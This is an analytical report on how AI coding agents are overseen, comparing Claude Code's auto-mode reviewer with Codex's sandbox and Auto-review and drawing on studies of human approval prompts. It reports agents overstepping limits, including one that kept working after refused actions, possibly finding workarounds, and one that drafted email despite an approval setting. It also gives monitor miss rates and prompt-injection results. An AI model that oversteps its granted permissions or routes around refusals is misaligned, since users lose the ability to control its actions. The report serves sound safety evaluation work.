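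The March sample is also small. A miss rate of 17% means about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The August figure of 11% falls within that range, so the difference could be due to chance even if the tests had been alike. Anthropic also changed the reviewer's rules between March and August.

The reviewer's miss rate can depend more on the kind of test than on the date. In March, the same reviewer missed real overreach at about three times the rate it missed generated data leaks. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of the March version, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests.

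A miss rate also depends partly on how much interruption a vendor will tolerate. In March, the reviewer's quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overreach but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. In a session with 500 safe actions, it would wrongly block about 42, compared with two for the full reviewer. A company that overreach could harm more might reasonably accept the extra interruptions to reduce misses.

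Anthropic also cites attack tests by two outside companies. The reviewer's miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The second result is weak evidence of the reviewer's effectiveness, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even in bypass mode.

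### From paid testers to ordinary users

The tester study is the strongest part of Anthropic's case, but the testers differed from ordinary users in ways that could have made them less careful. They weren't working in their own codebases, so they had nothing to lose by approving a deletion and may not have known which folders would matter to a real team. However, they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

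To match auto mode, which caught 89% of dangerous commands, the owners of a project would need to catch them at more than six times the testers' rate of 13.6%. The users' exact rate would probably differ in real work, but auto mode would probably still catch more obvious dangers than the average user. This is less certain for ambiguous actions, where auto mode has done worse and Anthropic has published no human figure for comparison.

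The average also doesn't show whether a minority of testers were consistently careful. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the 143 refusals could have come from a minority who nearly always check, or from testers who all check about one time in seven. The decline during sessions suggests that attention varied, but it doesn't rule out a stable group of careful reviewers. Someone in that group could lose protection by accepting a default chosen for the average user.

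Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 planted commands that testers refused, so replacing those testers with the reviewer would have let through only six more. Careful users could lose more protection with vague requests such as "clean up the PR", because they know what they meant and the reviewer has to infer it. Anthropic's March remark about a regression applies best to people who carefully read the commands an agent proposes in response to such requests.

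Expertise doesn't guarantee this kind of attention. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and 50 professional analysts chose that option 86% of the time. However, they were doing statistical analysis, not looking for dangerous commands.

The risk also depends on how much work an agent does. The testers missed nearly eight times as many commands as auto mode did. If those rates held in real use, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions as one in Manual mode before more of them got through. An agent left to work for longer stretches would attempt more actions, which would reduce that margin. Nobody would be watching when something got through, so a mistake could continue for hours before anyone noticed.

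### Willison's response and Anthropic's own caveat

In August, Simon Willison, who had criticised auto mode at its launch, accepted much of the argument. "Confirmation fatigue is real," he wrote, and he agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the harmful actions in the tester study.

Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage. He said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved it, but wanted more independent confirmation. Anthropic paid for the tester study and commissioned the Trajectory Labs evaluation, so neither fully meets that request. Willison also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop third-party software from doing hidden harm when the agent had an apparently ordinary reason to run it. The command would be of a familiar kind, and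 the reviewer would have no way to determine what the software would do.

Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm if an attacker gained control of them. Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval, not with a sandbox, so its comparison doesn't test this option. It objects to relying on sandboxes because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. But in its article on containment, Anthropic also argues that a defence based on a model will never be fully effective and can't be the only defence. This brings its position closer to Willison's, although he puts more weight on the boundary.

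Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is sensible if the reviewer is an engineer who knows the system and reads each command, as Kunsman says he does. But the tester study gives no evidence that people become that careful when the stakes are high. Even early in their sessions, the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. A company that follows Anthropic's advice should therefore make these reviews rare and assign them to someone who understands the system. Turning the ordinary prompts back on for production work would recreate the conditions in which the testers did badly.

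### No safety comparison between plans

Anthropic's August announcement doesn't separate consumer from enterprise users in any of its safety data. Its figures on approvals and settings combine all users. The testers worked in the vendor's environment and didn't represent any plan. The comparison of real sessions covers accounts that agreed to share their data, which organisations with strict confidentiality rules may be less likely to do.

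The only figure Anthropic gave for particular plans is that, among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users "ship about 25% more PRs". This figure doesn't measure how many dangerous actions got through. It may not measure auto mode's effect on output either, since people who hand more of their work to agents may be both more productive and more likely to adopt auto mode.

The data therefore provide no safety reason for starting Team users in auto mode six weeks before Enterprise users, and they don't show that the same default suits both groups. An agent at a large company may have access to systems that thousands of customers depend on, so a single miss could do far more damage than on a student's laptop. But the company may also have other protections. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use their settings to block commands that delete a folder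 and everything in it, and Gusto sends its agents' connections to outside tools through a controlled gateway.

A user's plan also doesn't show how technical they are. Anthropic argues in its article on containment that developers can usually judge a shell command, but that non-technical office workers shouldn't be expected to. Company plans include such workers too. Vorwerck reports, for example, that Garner Health gave Claude Code to all its employees, "across every function". The article recommends that administrators set an absolute boundary for people who lack the expertise to approve exceptions. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its general Claude apps, whose users are less likely to be programmers. It noted in the announcement that the August data applied specifically to Claude Code.

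## Independent studies of how people approve agent actions

Many people who use general-purpose agents don't write code, unlike Anthropic's testers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compares approving every action with two ways of reducing the number of approval prompts. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant.

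### One simulated day, three ways to supervise it

The participants followed the assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, in which it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Eleven actions were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, in which the assistant proposed to buy a $25 lounge pass, add $12 of travel insurance, permanently delete an old work timesheet, read the user's bank transactions, read private messages, post publicly that the user was travelling, and call the airport to confirm the flight. A plain sentence described each action, and nothing happened in the real world.

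Under per-action approval, participants allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. Under automated review, a model had reviewed the actions before the study began. It let eight run and referred the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. Unlike the reviewer in Claude Code, it never blocked an action itself. In the third group, participants set their own rules before the day started, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

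Yan measured how much overreach each group blocked and how many of the necessary actions went through, because someone who denied everything would block all the overreach but get nothing done. Yan also counted the prompts and measured the time spent on decisions, including writing rules.

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
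| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After adjustment for the actions and their order, self-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules therefore let through about 1.4 more of the seven overreach actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went through in every group.

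The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with per-action approval, but they didn't reliably save time. The adjusted saving was 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow over a longer period, since people write the rules once but get prompts repeatedly.

Yan assigned the first participants at random but later added people only to the rules group, which was smaller than the others. This could have biased the result if the people added later were more permissive. However, among the 94 valid participants from the randomised phase, the gap between rules and per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2).

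### How self-written rules let more through

Participants mostly used their rules to postpone the decision, choosing "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. The 35 participants faced a total of 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "do it automatically" rules let 15 run, and participants decided on the other 199 when prompted. They approved 133 of those, so 90% of the 148 overreach actions that ran had a person's explicit approval.

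If the rules group had approved those 199 actions at the per-action group's 40% rate, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the per-action group did. The rules group's higher approval rate therefore accounts for its whole shortfall.

Some of that higher rate could come from selection, because people who chose "never" didn't see prompts for those actions. This may matter a good deal for private messages, since only 23 of the 35 participants received the prompt. Selection can't explain the higher rate for the lounge pass, where 31 of the 35 received a prompt and 19 approved. Even if the other four had all refused, 54% of the group would have bought the pass, compared with 32% under per-action approval.

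Haste doesn't obviously explain the rise in approval either. The rules group spent about nine seconds on each prompt and the per-action group about eight, although the per-action group also had to approve easy requests such as searching the inbox. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, or took a prompt as a sign that their rules were working. Either explanation would fit the results, and Yan doesn't claim to know the cause.

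The four categories were also broad. "Never spend money" would have stopped both the lounge pass and the airport ride, so asking was a reasonable choice. Asking was less useful for private information, because every such action in the script was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing the user needed. Participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose to be asked. Some had told Yan before the task that the assistant should never do a particular thing, but then chose "ask me first" for that category. They approved the matching overreach action in 24 of 56 cases.

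Participants in all three groups reported a similar, high sense of control. A vendor that tested its permission settings by asking people whether they felt in control would have missed the difference in protection.

In the automated-review group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to a person, and people approved them 46% of the time. If it had refused every action it referred, it would have blocked all seven, but also three of the eleven necessary actions, including the airport ride. This was one fixed set of decisions about one script, so it is weak evidence of how accurate such a reviewer is in general. But it suggests that the same model can protect people very differently depending on whether the default is for it to refuse, as Claude Code's reviewer normally does, or to ask a person.

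Written rules have a further weakness outside the experiment, because software has to work out which actions they cover. Yan used a model to sort agents' tools into categories from their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut this to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%.

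*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which contain developers' instructions for Claude Code. It found that only about 4–16% of the security rules collected from them matched a built-in control, depending on how exact the match had to be. A deny rule can block a named command, but no built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls check commands and file paths, not the contents of a commit. In auto mode, such rules may still guide the reviewer, but that depends on a model's judgment.

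### Why people caught 60% in one study and 14% in another

Yan's per-action group refused about 60% of overreach actions, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The groups did different work on different prompts, and several of the differences could explain the gap.

The testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so fatigue explains little of the miss rate. In Yan's study, using automated review to cut the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't raise the refusal rate.

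How the prompt describes the action probably matters more. "Read your private messages" takes no technical knowledge to understand, while the effect of a shell command may depend on an unfamiliar option or file path. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving people similar requests with different amounts of explanation. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

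Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, with 20 people assigned to each of four versions of the prompt. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action refused 45% of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 57%, and adding the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps raised it to 68%. The rate reached 76% with the last version, which gave the same facts as the log but joined them into a statement of what the action would do, for example, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

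Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the consequence statement than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the benefit of joining the facts together is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. The median decision took 33 seconds with the consequence statement and 16 with the short description, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 8% to 14%. The extra time would add up if an agent asked for approval every few minutes.

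| Study | Who decided | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planted commands | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan, per-action approval | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Yan, automated review | 44 people outside software | 7 of 10 | 54% | About 11% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
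| Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 76% | 14% |

Poor descriptions can't explain the whole gap, because even the volunteers with the barest prompt caught more than three times the share that the testers did. Those volunteers only had to review requests. Yan likewise told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers had signed up for a coding study, so a prompt interrupted what they thought was their task. This difference probably explains much of the gap, and the testers' situation is closer to ordinary use of a coding agent.

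Bad requests were also much more common in the two smaller studies. Someone who has just refused to let an assistant read their bank transactions has more reason to examine the next prompt than a tester who had seen only routine commands. Yan's per-action group approved about 73% of all prompts, compared with the 97% approval rate Anthropic reports for Claude Code. Yet the refusal rate didn't rise under automated review, where seven prompts in ten were overreach. The frequency of bad requests may matter mainly when they are very rare, which neither of the smaller studies tested.

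The kind of action matters too. Under per-action approval, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport, which posed little danger, but only 21% let it post about their travels. Excluding the call, the group refused 68% of the remaining overreach, which widens the gap with Anthropic's testers. But participants in Yan's study could refuse an action without having spotted a problem. A person may decline a $25 lounge pass just to save the money, whereas refusing a dangerous shell command requires noticing that it is dangerous.

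Differences in expertise should have the opposite effect, since people who test software for a living should read commands better than people from outside the industry. Habit may have cancelled that advantage, but no study has given the same requests to both groups.

The 13.6% figure is the better guide to what prompts catch when people use a coding agent. With a consumer assistant, people can reach 60% when the prompt is clear and supervision is their only job. Everyday performance is probably lower, because real users get prompts for months, are busy with something else and rarely see a prompt for a bad action. Still, the 60% figure weakens any general claim that people can't supervise agents, and it gives vendors of consumer products a reason to improve the wording of prompts before removing them.

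### What developers say about their own approvals

Surveys can cover a wider range of work than these experiments, but they depend on people describing their own attention accurately. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and used the answers to design a survey. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

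About 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Many described checking only part of a request, such as the file name, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant prompts removed the benefit of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

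Respondents paid more attention to requests that seemed risky. Some 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly everyone was more willing to grant read-only access. But 62% would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator rights on their machine. A deny rule suits these limits better than a prompt, since the person has already decided.

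These answers are hard to reconcile with the testers' results. If half of developers read requests carefully, one might expect them to catch more than one in seven dangerous commands. The samples differ, people tend to overestimate their own diligence, and someone can read a command carefully without understanding it. In the same survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the interviewees said they understood only partly or not at all.

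Salerno and colleagues also found that a refusal may not achieve what the user wants. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. An agent denied permission to read a password file can look for another way to get the password, so a prompt about one action doesn't let the user rule out the whole approach.

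In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents to learn whether people who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions. They asked how often participants approved each of seven types of action without close review. These included reading secrets, running destructive commands and changing production settings.

Overall, 64% often did so for at least one of the seven types. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore a poor way to identify the careful approvers whom Anthropic's new default might leave worse off. The figures for single types were lower, from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so for each type of risky action, most developers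 did not report often doing so.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in each file, less often approved four of the seven types without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. This fits the experiment with volunteers, in which fuller prompts helped.

Of survey respondents who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The association remained after adjustment for how long and how often people had used agents. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and also supervise differently, by watching the agent's output and stepping in. The survey can't establish whether people became aware of a problem before or after they began approving actions this way.

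The two surveys also offer evidence on whether people in companies need different defaults. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types. These findings are compatible, because the first compares the same person's care in two settings and the second compares different groups of people. An organisation therefore can't assume that its developers will pay more attention when an agent could do more damage.

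How much autonomy developers give their agents may depend more on the developer than on the type of work. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning, testing and security. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities explained only 2%. Two colleagues on the same project could therefore supervise the same agent very differently if each chose their own settings.

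Neither survey used a representative sample. Respondents to the October survey came through professional contacts and social media. More than half worked in Sweden or Brazil, and the survey had no questions about company size or which tools they used. The November survey had 203 developers left from 583 submissions after incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast responses were removed. Most lived in the United States, and 79% used Claude Code. The researchers didn't ask whether people had already allowed some commands through rules. Approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can also be sensible.

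### What products offer instead of constant prompts

In the November survey, many developers wanted limits and records rather than more questions. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 59% of those whose answers the researchers coded mentioned tighter boundaries, a clearer view of the agent's actions, or a way to undo mistakes. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined how far existing designs meet such demands. They reviewed 21 systems, nearly all from research papers, that let individual users set an agent's permissions, then tried five commercial agents in late May and early June.

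Three aims recurred across the 21 research designs. Twelve designs tried to spare users effort, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting what the user would want. Eleven expressed permissions in a precise formal notation. Twelve enforced permissions deterministically, so that the same action under the same rule always got the same answer. None fully achieved all three aims. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial agents did.

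The five commercial agents tested were Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT in chat mode and ChatGPT in agent mode. Four of them relied at least partly on frequent approval prompts. Michael and Roesner found that the usual alternative was a check by an AI model, which users couldn't always see, adjust or turn off. Users tired of prompts could seldom replace them with a precise rule of their own.

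The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each connected tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and the request was recorded as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner concluded that a model had decided approval wasn't needed. They found no way to turn this off except by removing the tool's access. A draft does little harm, but a user who took the setting literally would have been wrong about the product's default behavior.

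By contrast, ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode controlled a browser on a remote machine and offered no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail there without asking, although chat mode needed approval to do so.

None of the five vendors publishes its agent's internal code, so these findings come from using the products. They describe what the agents offered, not how often a hidden check makes a bad decision. Vendors have changed several defaults since June. Codex came closest to giving users a clear choice. Its automated reviewer had a visible switch and was off by default, but the switch covered every tool in the session. A user couldn't, for example, let the reviewer handle test commands while personally approving every email.

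## OpenAI Codex: a restricted workspace, with approval at its edge

By default, Claude Code sends most shell commands to a reviewing model. Codex runs commands without review or approval as long as they stay inside the sandbox, and by default it asks the user when a command needs to go further.

### The two controls and their defaults

OpenAI splits oversight of Codex into two controls. The sandbox mode limits what a command can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval. Another setting determines who answers these requests.

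| Setting | Options | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | Read-only; workspace-write (edits inside the project); full access | Workspace-write, with the network off |
| Approval policy | `untrusted` (ask before any command not known to be safe); `on-request` (ask before crossing the boundary); `never` | `on-request` |
| Reviewer | The user; Auto-review | The user |

Turning off the approval prompts doesn't remove the sandbox's limits, because the two controls are separate. A user who picks `never` but keeps the sandbox gets an agent that does what it can inside the project without asking for approval. Bypass mode requires turning off both the prompts and the sandbox. OpenAI calls this combination Full access, and its command-line option has the alias `--yolo`.

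These defaults apply to a project under version control. In other folders, Codex recommends read-only mode, where it must ask before editing files or running commands. This is sensible because without version control the user may have no earlier copy to restore. Codex may also start in read-only mode until the user marks the folder as trusted.

The operating system enforces the sandbox. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) covers the macOS, Linux and Windows versions. The Windows version came late. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen recalls that in September 2025 Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even reads, or choose Full access.

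A sandbox can also have bugs. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI fixed bugs that could cause permission updates and child threads (sessions started from another session) to lose their sandbox restrictions, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*. Such bugs are a reason to keep other protections, and Bolin describes the sandbox as one layer on top of the model's training.

### Three actions at the default settings

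Suppose a programmer asks Codex to add a calendar to a web app. Codex first edits the page's source file, which is in the workspace, so it doesn't ask for approval and no model reviews the edit. A command that deleted the file would also run without approval or review. Git's records are read-only, so committed work should survive, but uncommitted changes may be lost.

Next, Codex tries to download a calendar package. The sandbox blocks the network, so Codex asks for approval. The user can allow the action once or allow that type of action for the session. If the approval lets the whole command run outside the sandbox, any installation script in the package also runs outside it, so a download that looks routine can deserve more attention than an edit.

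Finally, Codex tries to save a setting in the programmer's home directory, which is outside the workspace, so it asks for approval again. The workspace also includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`. Inside the project folder, the `.agents` and `.codex` folders and git's records are read-only. Codex needs approval to save a commit because doing so writes to git's records.

| Action | Default | Auto-review | Sandbox on, prompts off | Full access |
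|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the project | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Run a command that needs the network | User decides | Reviewer decides | Blocked | Runs |
| Write outside the workspace | User decides | Reviewer decides | Blocked | Runs |

Connected apps, such as an email or ticketing service, need a different safeguard because their actions aren't shell commands or file edits. Codex always requires approval for app actions labelled destructive, and it can ask about others labelled as having side effects. This protection is weaker than the sandbox because it depends on the app's developer to label actions correctly.

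Codex can also search the web while the network is off. By default, it searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

### How Auto-review answers a request

Auto-review sends approval requests to a second Codex agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits and actions inside it still run without review. The second agent handles requests to run commands outside the sandbox, use the network, edit files outside the workspace, take certain actions in connected apps, or open a new website in Codex's browser. The user still has to approve any other program on the computer before Codex can control it.

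The reviewer receives the proposed action and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks, but rarely does.

Anthropic, by contrast, withholds command output from Claude Code's reviewer. OpenAI's approach would help in a case like "cancel my job", because its reviewer could check the agent's choice against the list of jobs. But it also lets text that an attacker has planted in a file or web page reach the reviewer.

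The reviewer considers how risky the action is and whether the user authorised it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can run if the policy allows them. A high-risk action needs enough authorisation from the user and must not match a deny rule. The policy blocks critical-risk actions. It mainly covers leaks of private data, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and irreversible destruction. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

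After a denial, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result through a workaround. It must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a developer complained that they couldn't tell whether Codex had respected several refusals. The instruction addresses this complaint, but it works only if the model follows it. As a further check, Codex stops working on the user's latest message after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

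A user who disagrees with a denial can type `/approve` in the terminal and choose from up to ten recently denied actions, which permits one retry of that exact action in the same context. Auto-review still checks the retry. It takes the user's approval into account but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Users who want the final say have to switch back to answering requests themselves, which an organisation can prevent.

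### Off unless someone turns it on

Auto-review was optional when OpenAI released it in April 2026, and it appears to remain off by default. In May, approval requests went to the user by default. In early September, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions page, still recommended "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Users of the ChatGPT desktop app, which now includes Codex, had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could select it. Enabling it added "Approve for me" to the permissions menu but didn't select that option. The release notes Releasebot collected from 27 October to 18 November list no change to this default.

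Cost is no longer an obvious reason to leave the checks off. In May, OpenAI warned that the extra model calls could add to a customer's usage. By August, the checks were free and didn't count toward usage limits for anyone signed in with a ChatGPT account, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) strongly recommend the feature as "a safer default for deploying coding agents", but they don't explain why OpenAI left it optional. OpenAI may have had less need to change the default than Anthropic did, because Codex's sandbox already lets many shell commands run, whereas Claude Code's Manual mode asks about most of them.

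### What an organisation can set

Requirements, the limits that users can't override, can come from three sources. In order of priority, these are the policy an administrator enters through OpenAI's website, settings sent by Apple device-management software, and a file in a system directory. Unlike Claude Code, Codex combines the sources one setting at a time by default, so a lower-priority source can supply any setting that a higher one leaves blank.

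Managed defaults, which users can change, take precedence over the user's own configuration file and over configuration options given at launch. OpenAI says users can change the values in `managed_config.toml` during a session. But for compatibility with older versions, Codex also treats an approval policy or sandbox mode in that file as a requirement that permits only that value. An administrator who wants to set only a starting value for either setting should test whether users can change it.

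An administrator can also set a requirement that either lets users choose who reviews requests or makes Auto-review compulsory, in which case employees can't choose to answer the requests themselves.

The organisation can replace the part of the review policy that describes its own systems and risks, but Codex keeps its built-in instructions for the reviewer. OpenAI's sample policy lists the organisation's code host and build systems as trusted destinations. It classes uploads to unapproved file-sharing services as high risk and prohibits actions that would expose credentials or private source code to untrusted destinations. Individual users can also write a review policy, but the organisation's takes precedence.

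Requirements can include command rules, which either forbid a command or make Codex request approval. Codex matches these rules to the opening words of a command, so they may miss another command with a similar effect. For example, one of OpenAI's sample rules forbids `rm`, which deletes files, and suggests `git clean -fd` instead. That command permanently deletes files that git isn't tracking.

### A worked configuration

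Suppose a company limits its engineers to the `on-request` approval policy and the two sandboxed modes. It lets either the user or Auto-review answer approval requests, and it requires approval for `git push`. A managed default starts each session with Auto-review selected.

An engineer launches Codex with `--yolo`. The requirements don't allow full access, so Codex falls back to a sandboxed mode. The session starts with Auto-review, but the engineer can choose to answer approval requests personally until the next launch. Codex then edits the project freely and requests approval when it tries to push the result.

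If Auto-review is on, the reviewing agent may answer that request. A company that wants a person to decide on every push needs a stricter `prompt-user` rule, which requires fresh human approval. OpenAI documented these rules in version 0.167.0, released on 5 November, according to Releasebot. They partly address a limitation Michael and Roesner found, which is that Codex's reviewer switch is all-or-nothing.

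Now suppose the engineer also belongs to a group for contractors, whose policy only requires read-only mode. If that group comes first in the administrator's list, its policy applies and Codex ignores the engineers' policy. The engineer can no longer let Codex edit files without approval. But the company's rule about pushes and its limit on approval policies no longer apply to the engineer either, unless another source, such as a file on the machine, supplies them. Each group's policy should therefore contain every restriction its members need.

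Administrators can also vary the sandbox by machine, for example by giving Codex read-only access on laptops while allowing edits on development servers. Codex applies these settings based on the machine's name, but OpenAI warns that the name doesn't prove which device it is.

### The same starting values, but different control

OpenAI's documentation lists the same Codex defaults for individual and enterprise users, whereas Anthropic's defaults for Claude Code varied by plan between August and September.

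The plans differ in who can change those values. An individual can switch to Auto-review or Full access at any time. On a Business or Enterprise plan, an administrator can centrally disallow either option, which then appears as disabled in the menu. An individual can put a requirements file on their own computer, but can also delete it.

On an enterprise plan, developers can change any Codex setting that the organisation's requirements don't constrain. If the administrator does nothing, they can choose Full access, just as individual users can.

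### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

OpenAI's internal configuration gives Codex more freedom than the default in some ways and less in others. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its aim as letting the agent do everyday, low-risk work without interruption inside a bounded environment, while stopping riskier actions for review. It differs from the built-in defaults as follows:

| Setting | Built-in default | OpenAI's own staff |
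|---|---|---|
| Who answers requests | The user | Auto-review |
| Files Codex can edit | The current workspace | The workspace and the whole `~/development` folder |
| Network | Off | Listed sites allowed, some blocked, approval for unfamiliar ones |
| Full access | Available | Excluded by a requirement |
| Web search | Cached results, but users can choose live | Cached results only |

The wider file access lets an agent working on one project edit another in `~/development` without approval. OpenAI also lets Codex run some common commands outside the sandbox without asking, such as those that view pull requests or inspect a computing cluster. It blocks pastebin.com, a site where people can post text publicly.

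OpenAI also logs users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network activity. If security software flags something unusual, an AI agent uses these logs to compare what the user asked for with what Codex did, and passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI's sample configuration for customers leaves prompts out of the logs, and it advises organisations to keep them out unless company policy explicitly allows storing them. OpenAI also uses the sandbox, Auto-review and logging for the persistent agents it runs.

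Trębacz and colleagues give three security reasons for using a reviewer. First, frequent approval requests lead some people to choose Full access. Second, others write approval rules that are far too broad. A "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`, and one person had permanently approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals. Third, people who are tired or lack expertise approve commands they don't fully understand. This matches what Anthropic found among Claude Code users, so people still want to avoid approval prompts even when the agent runs in a sandbox.

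### Results from internal use and testing

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 actions from internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times, so Auto-review cut interruptions by a factor of 240.

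Customers with the default settings may not get the same results. If the snapshot reflects the internal configuration OpenAI described a week later, the larger workspace and list of approved sites kept some requests from reaching the boundary. A customer with network access turned off would probably see more than 7.2% of actions cross the boundary. The snapshot also doesn't include the number of dangerous actions among the 713 that the reviewer approved.

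For that, the best evidence comes from OpenAI's tests, mostly on artificial cases:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved, March 2026 | Refused 0.9% |
| Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Missed 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injection: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets, uploading data | Missed 0.7% |
| The prompt-injection test with destructive deletions and data tampering included | Missed 9.8% |

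The first result measures agreement with users, so it doesn't separate needless refusals from cases where the reviewer caught a user's mistake. The prompt-injection results depend heavily on which attacks count. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. That may be reasonable, but someone who loses a file might consider the loss more serious.

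The 9.7% miss rate for overreach is close to the 11% Anthropic reported for its reviewer in the tester study, but the tests used different actions, so they can't show which product is safer. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of the same synthetic cases people would have caught, so their results are stronger evidence for choosing Auto-review over Full access than for choosing it over a careful person.

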